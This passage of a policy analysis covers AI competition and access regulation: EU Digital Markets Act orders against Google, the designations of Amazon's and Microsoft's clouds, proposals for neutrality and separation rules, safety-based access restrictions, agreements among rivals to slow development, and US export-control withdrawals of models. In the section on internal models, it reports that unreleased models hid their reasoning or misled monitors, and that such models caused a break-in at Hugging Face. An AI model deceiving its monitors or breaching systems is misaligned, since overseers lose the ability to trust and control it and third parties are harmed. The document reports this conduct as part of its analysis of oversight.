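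*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives the most favourable economic assessment of access duties set in advance. People can use several assistants, but they generally carry one phone, so every assistant has to reach them through that phone's operating system. Google's control of Android could therefore tip the market for assistants, just as its default contracts helped it keep the search market. Authorities spent more than a decade trying to restore competition in search and did not succeed. Scott Morton thinks acting before a monopoly forms would be cheaper and more likely to work.

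Scott Morton approved of the April draft on the condition that the Commission adopt and enforce it as written. She particularly valued simultaneous hotwords, because they would let people use several assistants and would weaken the power of a single default. The Commission delayed that feature until 2028. But the draft already allowed Google to set eligibility criteria, so certification develops an idea she had accepted. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, welcomed the final decision.

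Scott Morton also expects the order to attract AI companies to Europe, since American developers have no similar right of access at home. The order should make Europe a more attractive market to serve, but it is less likely to make companies move there, because a developer in California can offer its assistant to Europeans on the same terms.

She sees Apple as the largest gap. Google's deal to supply models for Siri is outside the Android order, and she recommends investigating it separately. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the models, but Google pays Apple over $20 billion a year for search, so the two could easily hide a payment for AI distribution in the larger sum. Apple has kept the new Siri out of Europe and blamed the DMA. If it launches there, rivals should be entitled to the same iPhone features. Until then, European iPhone owners get neither Apple's assistant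 nor rivals with equal access, which is a drawback of setting duties in advance.

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google also appealed against the search-data order. Neither appeal automatically suspends Google's duties.

### Search data and the fines

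The search-data order implements Article 6(11). From January 2027, Google must share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with eligible search engines. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that AI chatbots with search functions qualify. Google can charge for the data under a set formula and can first assess whether a recipient would pose serious security or privacy risks.

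The safeguards make the data less useful. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, recipients get the data at least a week late and without rare or revealing queries, which are often the ones a small search engine handles worst. BTW Media reports that recipients can use the data only to develop and improve search services. Allcott and colleagues estimate that full access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate by little more than one percentage point, which also suggests a modest benefit.

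Specification decisions carry no fines, but the European Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks its duties. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The €890 million total is roughly what Google planned to spend on data centres and other capital projects every two days in 2026, so the threat of further penalties probably matters more than the fines.

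The self-preferencing decision covers nine Google services, including a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Google and the Commission are still discussing how the decision's principles apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into search. That question could become the most important part of the case. The DMA's definition of ranking includes services that present only one result, so an assistant that names a single hotel can still fall under the rule. But the Commission would have to find out why the assistant chose that hotel, which is much harder than measuring a box on a search results page.

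In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that compliance means removing instant prices for hotels and flights. A company can satisfy an equal-treatment rule by making its own service worse instead of improving its rivals' position. Users then lose at first, and gain only if competitors use the opportunity to offer something better.

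### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Until December 2026, no cloud service had duties under the DMA. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, so their services had stayed below the usual thresholds. The Commission can still designate a service after a market investigation, and it opened two in November 2025. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure and gave them six months to comply.

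In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission describes the two companies as the largest cloud providers in the EU, with a lead of nearly two decades. It found that their proprietary features make it difficult for customers to switch and that their investments in AI reinforce this dependence. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court. Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored the growing power of Google's cloud, according to Foo (2026) in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Google's cloud is smaller, but Microsoft has a point about AI, because Google owns more AI chips than either Amazon or Microsoft.

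The designations will help customers leave a cloud more than they will help developers get access to one. Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly apply to clouds. A gatekeeper can't restrict switching between software services that customers reach through its cloud, and it must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. The DMA also requires fair and non-discriminatory access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. It doesn't oblige Amazon to rent scarce accelerators to a rival or to fill the rival's order before its own.

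Another general duty, which may be more useful to developers, bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The FTC found that cloud companies received their AI partners' revenue trends and estimates of future needs, which could help the cloud companies build competing products. Nobody has tested whether an order for chips counts as protected data. A third Commission investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud computing, is still open and could lead to new duties.

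In July 2025, a cloud inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had similarly found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for other cloud providers to compete. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies strategic market status, the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, but the recommendation itself imposed no duties.

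In the EU, Microsoft will be the first company with duties covering both compute and a user interface, because the Commission designated Windows in 2023 and Azure's duties take effect in June 2027. The two sets of duties are separate, and neither addresses what Microsoft could do with Azure and Windows together, such as reserving new chips for Copilot while delaying a rival that needs both. Google, which has the most complete joint control, has strict duties for Android and Search but none for its cloud.

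### Four proposals for wider rules

In February 2026, Besanson and Celani proposed requiring inference suppliers to be neutral between their own apps and those of other companies. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler proposed banning unjust discrimination by model providers. Older proposals would regulate parts of the AI industry as utilities, or bar a company from owning both a bottleneck and businesses that depend on it.

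| Proposal | What it changes | Main cost | What a regulator would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral inference | Outside apps get the same quality of service as the supplier's own | The supplier's own users wait longer in a shortage | Speed, limits and features, continuously |
| Ban on unjust discrimination | Customers in the same position get the same terms unless there is a good reason | Disputes over what counts as a good reason | Individual complaints |
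| Utility regulation | A regulator sets prices and a duty to serve | Prices that may discourage investment | Costs, capacity and the order of service |
| Structural separation | The supplier no longer owns a competing business | Lost efficiencies and a difficult split | Ownership and contracts |

### Neutral inference

The neutrality rule directly addresses the quality gap in Besanson's formal model. Suppose a supplier can answer 100,000 requests a second, and at busy times its own assistant sends 70,000 and outside apps send 50,000. If the supplier serves itself first, none of its own requests wait, but 40% of the outside ones do. Under a neutrality rule, about 17% of each group would wait. The assistant's users would be worse off, but the supplier would have more reason to add capacity.

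A regulator that banned every technical advantage of designing a model and an app together would make the supplier's assistant worse without helping anyone.

Neutral prices are harder to define. In the earlier price-squeeze example, the supplier charged a rival $25 a month per subscriber and sold its own assistant for $20. It could book the same $25 charge against its own assistant, which would then lose $5 a month per subscriber on paper. But that money would only move between two parts of the same company, so the rival still couldn't compete. A regulator would also have to require the retail price to cover the access charge, as European price-squeeze law can do for a dominant company.

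The supplier could escape a neutral inference rule by never selling its best model through an API, or by closing the API. Regulators could forbid suddenly withdrawing access, but a general duty to sell every new model would discourage companies from developing them and might force the release of models that aren't ready. The rule would help companies that build apps on someone else's model, but not developers that need chips to train their own. It would work best when the supplier wants to keep selling to those companies anyway.

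### A ban on unjust discrimination

Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposal resembles common carriage, the old duty of railways and telephone companies to serve the public on reasonable terms. Since 1934, the American Communications Act has forbidden telephone companies "unjust or unreasonable discrimination", which leaves room for differences that have a good reason. Suppose steady use costs a model provider $2 per million words and unpredictable use costs $3. Under the same rule, the provider could charge $4 to a newspaper with steady use and $5 to one with unpredictable use. It couldn't charge $8 to a third newspaper that uses the model in the same way as one of the others but has criticised the provider.

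A rule of this kind needn't be limited to competitors, so it could protect people whom the essential-facilities doctrine doesn't cover. A hospital or journalist who lost an account could demand an explanation from the provider and appeal to someone who could reverse the decision. This would address unaccountable power more directly than a rule that only protects rival apps. The rule would do little about a slanted answer given to every user.

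One objection is that a phone company can carry a call without knowing what it is about, while a model provider has to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud, and may refuse others because it fears a catastrophe. Regulators would have to judge whether many of these refusals were justified. Where several good models are available, a customer can also switch faster than a regulator can decide a complaint, so the rule would matter most to customers refused by all the leading providers.

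US net neutrality rules for internet providers are another warning, because they did not last. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the agency lacked the authority to impose them. A duty on model providers would probably need a new law from Congress to last.

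### Utility rules and structural separation

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to the layers of AI. This body of law includes non-discrimination rules, price regulation and structural separation.

Compute prices would be difficult to regulate because chips go out of date quickly. A $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year, before electricity and staff, if it lasts six years, and $10,000 a year if it lasts three. A regulator that assumed six years could discourage new data centres, while one that assumed three could let the owner charge far too much. During a shortage, a low regulated price would also cause demand for chips to exceed supply, so the regulator would need a rule about who goes first. Utility rules are easier to justify for parts that change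 slowly, such as the power supply.

Lina Khan made the best-known modern case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), before she chaired the FTC. A company that competes with its own customers has a lasting reason to treat them badly, and regulators struggle to detect every way it can do so. Separation removes that reason by keeping the company out of the competing business. A cloud company with no AI assistant of its own would gain nothing by delaying one assistant to help another, unless someone paid it to.

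Congress faced the same problem with American railroads more than a century ago. Some railroads owned coal mines and also carried coal for independent miners. They could charge those miners high rates or send more of the scarce coal cars to their own mines. The commodities clause of 1906 therefore barred railroads from carrying across state lines most goods that they had produced or owned.

The Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1909 but held that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares. Later decisions stopped some railroads from using sham subsidiaries to evade the clause, but in 1936 the Court let a railroad owned by U.S. Steel carry its parent's products. By reorganising, companies kept much of the combination that Congress had banned. AI companies already use minority stakes, long leases and joint ventures, so a separation law based only on ownership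 would be even easier to avoid.

The break-up of AT&T went further. By 1974, when the government sued, AT&T had spent years obstructing long-distance competitors such as MCI despite federal regulation. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone networks in January 1984 and kept its long-distance business. The seven new regional companies that ran the local networks had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and couldn't offer ordinary long-distance service themselves. By the mid-1990s, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue had fallen from about 90% to roughly half.

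This is good evidence that separation can open a market, but because the local companies were still monopolies, it also required regulators and a duty of equal access. A federal judge spent more than a decade deciding what the companies could do. Congress replaced the settlement in 1996, and one of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

AI companies have no dividing line as clear as the one between local and long-distance calls. If Google had to sell its cloud and data centres, it would lose joint control of compute and the interface, but it could still favour Gemini on Android. If it had to sell Android instead, phone makers might treat assistants more equally, but Google could still give Gemini priority over its cloud customers. Removing both conflicts would take at least two sales, and Google Search would still give Gemini a very large audience.

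Separate ownership could have serious drawbacks. The owners of compute and the interface might each add a margin, as in the earlier example with prices of $50 and $75, though competition among cloud companies would limit this. Engineers can also make chips, models and apps cheaper to run by designing them together. A strict rule would have kept Amazon and Google from investing in Anthropic, which might have weakened a company that now competes with both.

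Judges have been reluctant to order even the sale of Chrome, so separation would almost certainly require legislation. The law would have to cover contracts as well as ownership, because otherwise Google could sell its data centres to investors, lease them back for twenty years and still decide which developers got the chips.

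## Where opening access fails or creates new dangers

Access duties are based on the assumption that users are better off when rivals can use what a dominant company controls. This is reasonable for a phone's home button, but much less safe for models that can break into computer networks, as some could by 2026.

### Telling safety from exclusion

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers. It gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to about a dozen organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Besanson, Mythos Preview topped cybersecurity benchmarks that Opus 4.7 did not. Such a model helps people fix security flaws and also helps people exploit them, so Anthropic had an obvious safety reason to choose its users carefully. But a security company without the model could lose customers to one that has it.

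Besanson describes restrictions of this kind with two numbers. The first, the tier gap, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the public one, divided by the restricted model's capability. For example, test scores of 80 and 60 give a gap of 0.25. The second is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. Besanson proposes that regulators look closely when the product of the two exceeds 0.2, unless the supplier is open about its reasons. For Mythos Preview, a gap of 0.25 to 0.40 and an excluded share of 0.95 give a product of 0.24 to 0.38. The product is only about 0.03 for Google's restricted models and 0.04 for OpenAI's.

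The excluded share looks too low, since a dozen partners among Anthropic's 300,000 business customers would leave out more than 99.99%, but correcting it barely changes the result. A more serious flaw is that the measure counts excluded customers regardless of who they are. A company that sold its best model to everyone except its three closest rivals would score almost zero, even though this is the clearest case of foreclosure. A company that limited a dangerous model to hospitals and power companies would score very high.

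Besanson therefore adds a safety exception. To qualify, the supplier must publish in advance its reason for restricting access, admit every organisation with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for a wider release. Besanson judges that Anthropic had met all three conditions by April 2026, because it had explained its purpose, admitted Google and Microsoft, and promised a broad release once it had suitable safeguards.

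The presence of Google and Microsoft is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Both have invested in Anthropic, and Google supplies much of its compute, so Anthropic had good reason to keep them happy. Its treatment of a small competitor with nothing to offer in return would be more informative.

A restriction on access is worthwhile if it prevents more damage than customers lose in benefits. Suppose an unrestricted release would cause $2 billion of expected damage, and a restriction would prevent 60% of it, or $1.2 billion, but cost excluded customers $800 million. The restriction would be worthwhile. If another developer releases an equally capable model three months later, the restriction might prevent only 10% of the damage, or $200 million, and would no longer be justified. The formula in Besanson's appendix adds the damage that a restriction fails to prevent instead of subtracting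 it, so the least effective restriction would score highest. Besanson's illustrative figures for restricted cybersecurity models range from a net loss of $5 billion a year to a net gain of $5 billion, so they don't show whether such restrictions help.

A regulator who had to judge a particular refusal could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests a safety reason | Suggests exclusion |
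|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company described the danger before it chose its partners | The explanation appeared after a rival complained |
| Choice of partners | Rivals with good security get access | Rivals wait while less secure customers get access |
| The company's own products | They have the same limits | They offer customers the capability that rivals can't have |
| Contract terms | They cover security, such as logging and staff checks | They also demand exclusivity or business data |
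| Duration | The restriction ends when safeguards pass a test or similar models are widely available | It continues without a new reason |
| Internal documents | Staff discuss misuse | Staff discuss competitors' sales |

A company's treatment of its own products is probably the best evidence of whether it really fears misuse. If it does, it would give up some of its own sales, which is expensive to fake. A company can still both fear misuse and want to limit competition, and an honest one may be unable to publish the details of a danger without helping attackers. An independent examiner could see those details in confidence.

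A wrongly excluded rival may lose months of business, or even close, but if a regulator wrongly orders wide access to a dangerous model, attackers may use it before anyone can withdraw it. This is a good argument for leaving a restriction in place during a review, provided the review has a short deadline. Otherwise a company could use the review to delay its rivals, much as one developer fears Google could use security checks on Android.

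### Models kept for internal use

Besanson's conditions apply when a supplier offers different models to different customers, so a company could avoid them by withholding its strongest model from every customer. American and European law both make it hard to demand access to something its owner has never offered to outsiders. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* describes a further gap in the Digital Markets Act. A stand-alone AI company can become a gatekeeper only if its service fits one of the Act's existing categories, such as search engines or virtual assistants, and a model without outside users would fit none of them.

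*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

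The sources are anonymous, and some may hope to influence the debate they describe. But there is public evidence that the strongest models are well ahead of what customers can use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model internal stops strangers from misusing it, but other dangers remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that insiders could misuse an unreleased model or adversaries could obtain it.

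Internal use can also increase a company's power over rivals, because a better model can speed up the company's own research and may extend its lead without any change in what it sells. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies would offer products for business, science and mathematics based on their best models without releasing the models themselves. A legal software start-up could then no longer build on the best model through an API, and the developer might sell legal work directly to the start-up's clients. Outsiders would benefit from the model only through the developer's own products, so joint control of compute and the interface would be more valuable than it is now.

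Depending on API sales won't stop developers from withholding their best models if all the leading developers think their models are unsafe to sell, or if a model is worth more to its developer for internal use than on the market. A regulator could order a release, but that would be the worst possible response if the model really is dangerous.

Inspection is a better response, because it can hold a company accountable for a model without giving anyone else access to it. Toner suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Checks just before a release face heavy commercial pressure to finish quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in June 2026 for mandatory technical testing and audits of frontier models.

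Mills reports that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Inspectors would therefore need training records and logs of what the model had done, as well as the chance to question it. They would also need to know who in the company uses the model and for what. This information would not help a rival that wants to build on the model.

Competing developers have the skills to test one another's models, but they have done little of this with unreleased ones. A 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly available models. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggested that antitrust concerns might be holding back joint work on unreleased systems.

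### Agreements between rivals to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies six days later.

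The subscribers argue that an agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require gives customers less for their money. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. The weakest part of their case is probably the claim that an agreement exists, because public support for a rival's essay isn't obviously a promise to do anything.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which compares how an agreement harms competition with how it may help it. Safety doesn't fit easily into this comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme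 Court rejected this as an objection to competition itself, which only Congress could accept.

Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised the proposal. The law would treat such limits differently depending on their form. A fixed ceiling on capability would be close to an agreement to restrict quality, which competition law treats severely. A safety test that any developer can pass looks more like a technical standard, which courts often allow.

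The fairness of the test would depend largely on who ran it. Steel companies once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical pipes out of its model code. They won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged one another's safeguards, they could hold back a newcomer in the same way. An independent tester with published criteria would reduce that risk.

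Anthropic's earlier position raises a different problem. According to a June 2026 article in Lawfare, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a sensible position for a company that fears losing its place to a less careful rival, but companies also fix prices by each agreeing to act only if the others do.

American officials have shown little sympathy for AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin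 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The suspicion of collusion is reasonable, since rivals that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices and customers, and *Trinko* cited the risk of collusion as one reason to avoid forced sharing. It applies less to a limit that binds only the most capable models, because smaller developers could keep catching up while the leaders waited. AI companies can also cooperate when their commercial interests align. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes them sharing information about attempts to train rival models on their outputs. Unlike a pause by the leaders, that cooperation protects them from followers.

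Most lawyers who have written about the problem want something short of an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views, and the most common was that the agencies should give guidance and leave the law unchanged. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted, because of the engineers' case, that the law lets agencies weigh safety against competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

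Guidance would help most with routine cooperation. Just Security describes researchers who find a weakness that probably affects other companies' models but can't simply call their counterparts, because each contact may need a slow legal review. Guidance that clearly allows them to share such warnings would solve much of this problem. The FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry on guidance for collaboration between competitors in February 2026. In its response, the Mercatus Center proposed asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output or suppress innovation. Sharing a warning would easily pass that test, but a joint slowdown probably wouldn't.

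Guidance wouldn't fully protect a slowdown either. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue, as the four subscribers did. The safest legal route is for Congress to impose the limit, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement among themselves. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, also wants Congress to act, but her reason is that self-regulation by big technology companies is "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

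### Whether access duties speed up the race

Access duties could make restraint harder even if the law allowed joint limits. They could increase the number of developers that need to check one another's compliance, and four developers form six pairs while twelve form 66. They could also shorten the leader's lead, which leaves less time for caution. A developer that is six months ahead can do four months of extra testing and still release first, but if access to better chips lets a rival narrow the gap to two months, the developer would lose its lead by doing the same testing.

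This argument is strongest for access to compute, because chips determine who can train a frontier model. During a shortage, though, an order to share chips would mainly move training from one developer to another, and the total amount of training might not rise until someone built more data centres. The argument is weaker for interfaces. An order that lets a small assistant read an Android screen helps it reach users, but the assistant may well run on a model somebody else trained. The order could still add some pressure, since Google would need a better Gemini to keep users it can no longer hold through defaults.

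ICLE makes nearly the opposite prediction, that early access duties could discourage innovation in AI, which it considers a drawback. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down might welcome that, although the duties could just as easily discourage work on safety. Both predictions may be right, but for different companies, because access duties could help followers move faster while giving leaders less reason to invest. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Protecting a monopoly would still be a poor way to improve safety, since a developer with a long lead may use it to increase profits or build its next model instead of doing more testing.

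### When the government takes control

If private companies can't agree on limits and rivals can't safely have access to everything, the state is usually the only supervisor left. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A government that can have models withdrawn or held back has something close to a licensing power.

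Anthropic holds compute only by contract and has no large consumer platform, so the government didn't need joint control to stop its models. But an order like this is much more powerful when there are few owners. To remove an AI capability from a country with a hundred independent developers, clouds and phone makers, a government would have to find and persuade each of them. If four companies control both the compute and the user interfaces, it needs only four orders. It could also try to use the powers that joint control gives a company, for example by asking for records of what people tell their assistants or pressing for a change in what the assistants say. These companies also have more to lose by refusing, because they depend on the government for contracts, merger approvals and chip-export licences. Their size gives them some protection too, since a government can't easily shut down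 a company whose cloud runs its own offices.

Some critics fear cooperation between AI companies and the government more than conflict between them. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting only itself and the US government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Baker relied on second-hand accounts of Amodei's remarks, and Amodei replied with a long public defence of the company's approach, so the accusation is poor evidence of what Anthropic intends. Such an arrangement is still a real possibility, because inspections of unreleased models would give a few officials knowledge and influence that nobody else outside the companies had.

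The usual reply is that public power is more accountable than private power. Officials must obey the law, courts can overturn their decisions, legislatures can question them, and voters can remove the people who appointed them. A user has no comparable rights against the owner of an assistant. If accountability requires someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences, the state should be more accountable than a company.

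In June Anthropic had less legal recourse than this reply suggests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials exceeded their powers, but it can't rely on the usual rule that a court will set aside an arbitrary decision. The withdrawal also ended after 19 days. A judge can suspend an order that quickly in an emergency, but a full ruling normally takes much longer. Customers who had built products on the two models were in an even weaker position, since the order wasn't addressed to them.

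Congress can summon officials and change the statute, but it would rarely do either within 19 days. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The June episode complicates that argument, because the executive moved very quickly and only the institutions that could check it were slow.

Publishing the reasons would have helped, even after the event. Some secrecy is justifiable if the full reasons would reveal how to misuse a model, but the criteria, deadlines and name of the responsible official could still be public.

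The competition authorities are not a separate check on the White House either. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. The president therefore has considerable influence over export controls, the government's purchases of AI and both federal antitrust agencies. An AI company in a dispute with one agency has reason to worry about the others, and an access duty enforced by the FTC would add to the president's influence.

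The European Commission's order against Meta shows that governments can exercise power more accountably. Meta could argue its case before the Commission issued the order and can now challenge the published reasons in court. American export law does not guarantee a company in Anthropic's position a hearing in advance. Congress could offer similar protection by replacing the informal system with a statute that lists the grounds for withdrawing a model, requires written reasons within days, and gives the developer and its customers a fast appeal.
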